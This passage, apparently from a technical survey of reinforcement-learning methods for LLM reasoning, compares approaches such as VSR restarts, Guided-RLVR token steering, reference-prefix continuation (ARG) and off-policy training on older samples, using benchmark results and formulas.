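On BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks, VSR raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.4% to 47.6%. Most of the gain came from restarting at intermediate states, since choosing among them at random achieved 46.1%. VSR generated 39 million tokens, compared with 81 million for the baseline, partly because continuations are shorter than full attempts. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it generated only about 5% fewer tokens than the baseline.

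In mathematics, VSR started from partial solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy on six benchmarks was 15.4% with GRPO, 17.1% with randomly chosen beginnings of expert solutions and 19.1% with VSR. A control that only moved samples between prompts reached 15.0%. These were single runs, but they suggest that moving samples between very hard prompts can do little if the model hardly ever solves them.

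### Steering the sampler

*Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes individual tokens during generation. When the model is uncertain at a sentence boundary, a small network chooses a word such as "Wait" and raises that word's probability to 0.5. Eight of the ten responses in each group receive this guidance.

The loss uses the policy's unmodified probabilities and does not correct for the guidance. Therefore, if a word had probability 0.01 before the boost, the model learns from it about 50 times as often as it would on-policy. When the loss excluded the positions of the inserted words, pass@1 on the MATH benchmark fell from 65.6% to 63.8%, so learning these words appears to be part of the benefit.

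On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with plain GRPO had a pass@1 of 62.1% and a pass@16 of 79.4%. The guided version raised pass@16 to 80.6%. On AIME 2024, guidance raised pass@128 from 46.7% to 53.3%, or two more problems out of 30. It added 12.6% to the GPU time, not counting the network's initial training on DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

The sampling change alone doesn't explain these gains. Choosing the inserted words at random lowered pass@16 to 77.2%, below plain GRPO. The method also rewards reasoning that makes the final answer more predictable, and without that bonus it scored about the same as GRPO.

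### Continuing a reference solution

If every response to a prompt fails, one option is to insert a correct solution from a person or a stronger model. Fully correcting for the changed sampling would remove almost all of the solution's effect, because a solution that is certain to appear in the group but has probability $e^{-100}$ under the policy would get a weight of $e^{-100}$. Without correction, the model trains on text it would almost never write itself. When Wang, Liu and Wang fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct directly on expert solutions, its average accuracy fell from 15.7% to 6.9%.

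A compromise is to show the model the beginning of the reference and let it write the rest. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, derive how much to show. Their ideal training distribution ν consists of the model's own correct responses. If the model continues from a prefix of length t, and training uses the whole reference when the continuation fails, the resulting distribution $Q_t$ satisfies

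$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|\nu)=\log\frac{p}{\pi(\text{reference})}-d_tS_t+(1-d_t)\log(1-d_t).$$

Here $p$ is the success rate, $d_t$ is the chance of producing a different correct continuation, and $S_t$ is the negative log-probability of the rest of the reference. A longer prefix usually raises $d_t$ but lowers $S_t$, so the best prefix length roughly maximises $d_t S_t$.

ARG learns which prefix lengths work well across prompts. Late in one run, continuations succeeded 44% of the time when the prefix left a quarter of the reference's total surprisal, and 24% of the time when it left half. ARG still came to favour the shorter prefix, because it left more of the solution for the model to generate.

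ARG generates up to eight additional continuations for each all-failure group of eight. It trains on the prefix as well as the continuation, without importance weights. The table shows average pass@12 on five benchmarks with a total of 150 problems:

| Method | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0 | 62.7 |
| Full reference in all-failure groups | 56.7 | – |
| Eight more attempts without a prefix | 60.0 | – |
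| ARG | 67.3 | 70.0 |

Adding either the full reference or eight more unaided attempts did worse than plain GRPO, so extra sampling alone does not explain ARG's gain. But ARG does not try to make correct responses equally likely. In the A and B example, A would still be ten times as likely as B under its ideal distribution.

### Training on older samples

Leaving out the correction can also help when the samples come from an older copy of the policy. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study a version of REINFORCE that updates its sampling distribution only once every S gradient steps. With $\pi_0$ as the sampling policy, $r_i$ as the reward and $J_0$ as the average reward under $\pi_0$, each logit changes at the rate

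$$\dot z_i = \pi_0(i)\,r_i - J_0\,\pi(i).$$

On-policy training corresponds to S = 1. With a large S, the policy approaches $\pi_0(i)\,r_i/J_0$, which is each response's initial probability multiplied by its reward and rescaled. If two equally rewarded responses, A and B, start at 0.20 and 0.02, they end a completed stage at 0.909 and 0.091. Training on old samples can therefore keep their ratio at ten, whereas on-policy gradients would have widened it.

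The paper's main comparison assumes unequal positive rewards, exact gradients, a single best option and a clear second-best. If the best of K options starts with a small probability x, on-policy training needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ updates to get close to that option. With S on the order of 1/x, the off-policy method needs at most on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$ updates. For three options and x = 0.01, these expressions are 10,000 and about 460, ignoring constant factors.

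On-policy training is slow because it falls into the corner trap. Off-policy training avoids the trap because each sufficiently complete stage raises the odds of the best option. If the best two rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, each such stage raises those odds by at least 11%, however rare the best option is. When the starting policy is already good, a large S mainly delays progress, and training eventually converges at the same 1/T rate for every S, where T is the number of gradient steps.

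Finite samples weaken the protection for rare responses. A dataset of 80 responses, the number sampled in ten steps with groups of eight, still has a 20% chance of not containing B. Training to convergence on a dataset without B would drive B's probability towards zero.

The samples also have to be refreshed eventually. In the earlier three-armed bandit, where the best option started with a probability of 1%, a single endless stage would raise it to only 6.7%. Stale data caused a similar stall in VSR's BabyAI experiment, where a model trained with a buffer that was never updated improved faster at first but finished with a success rate of 36.7%, compared with 47.6% when recent responses replaced old ones.
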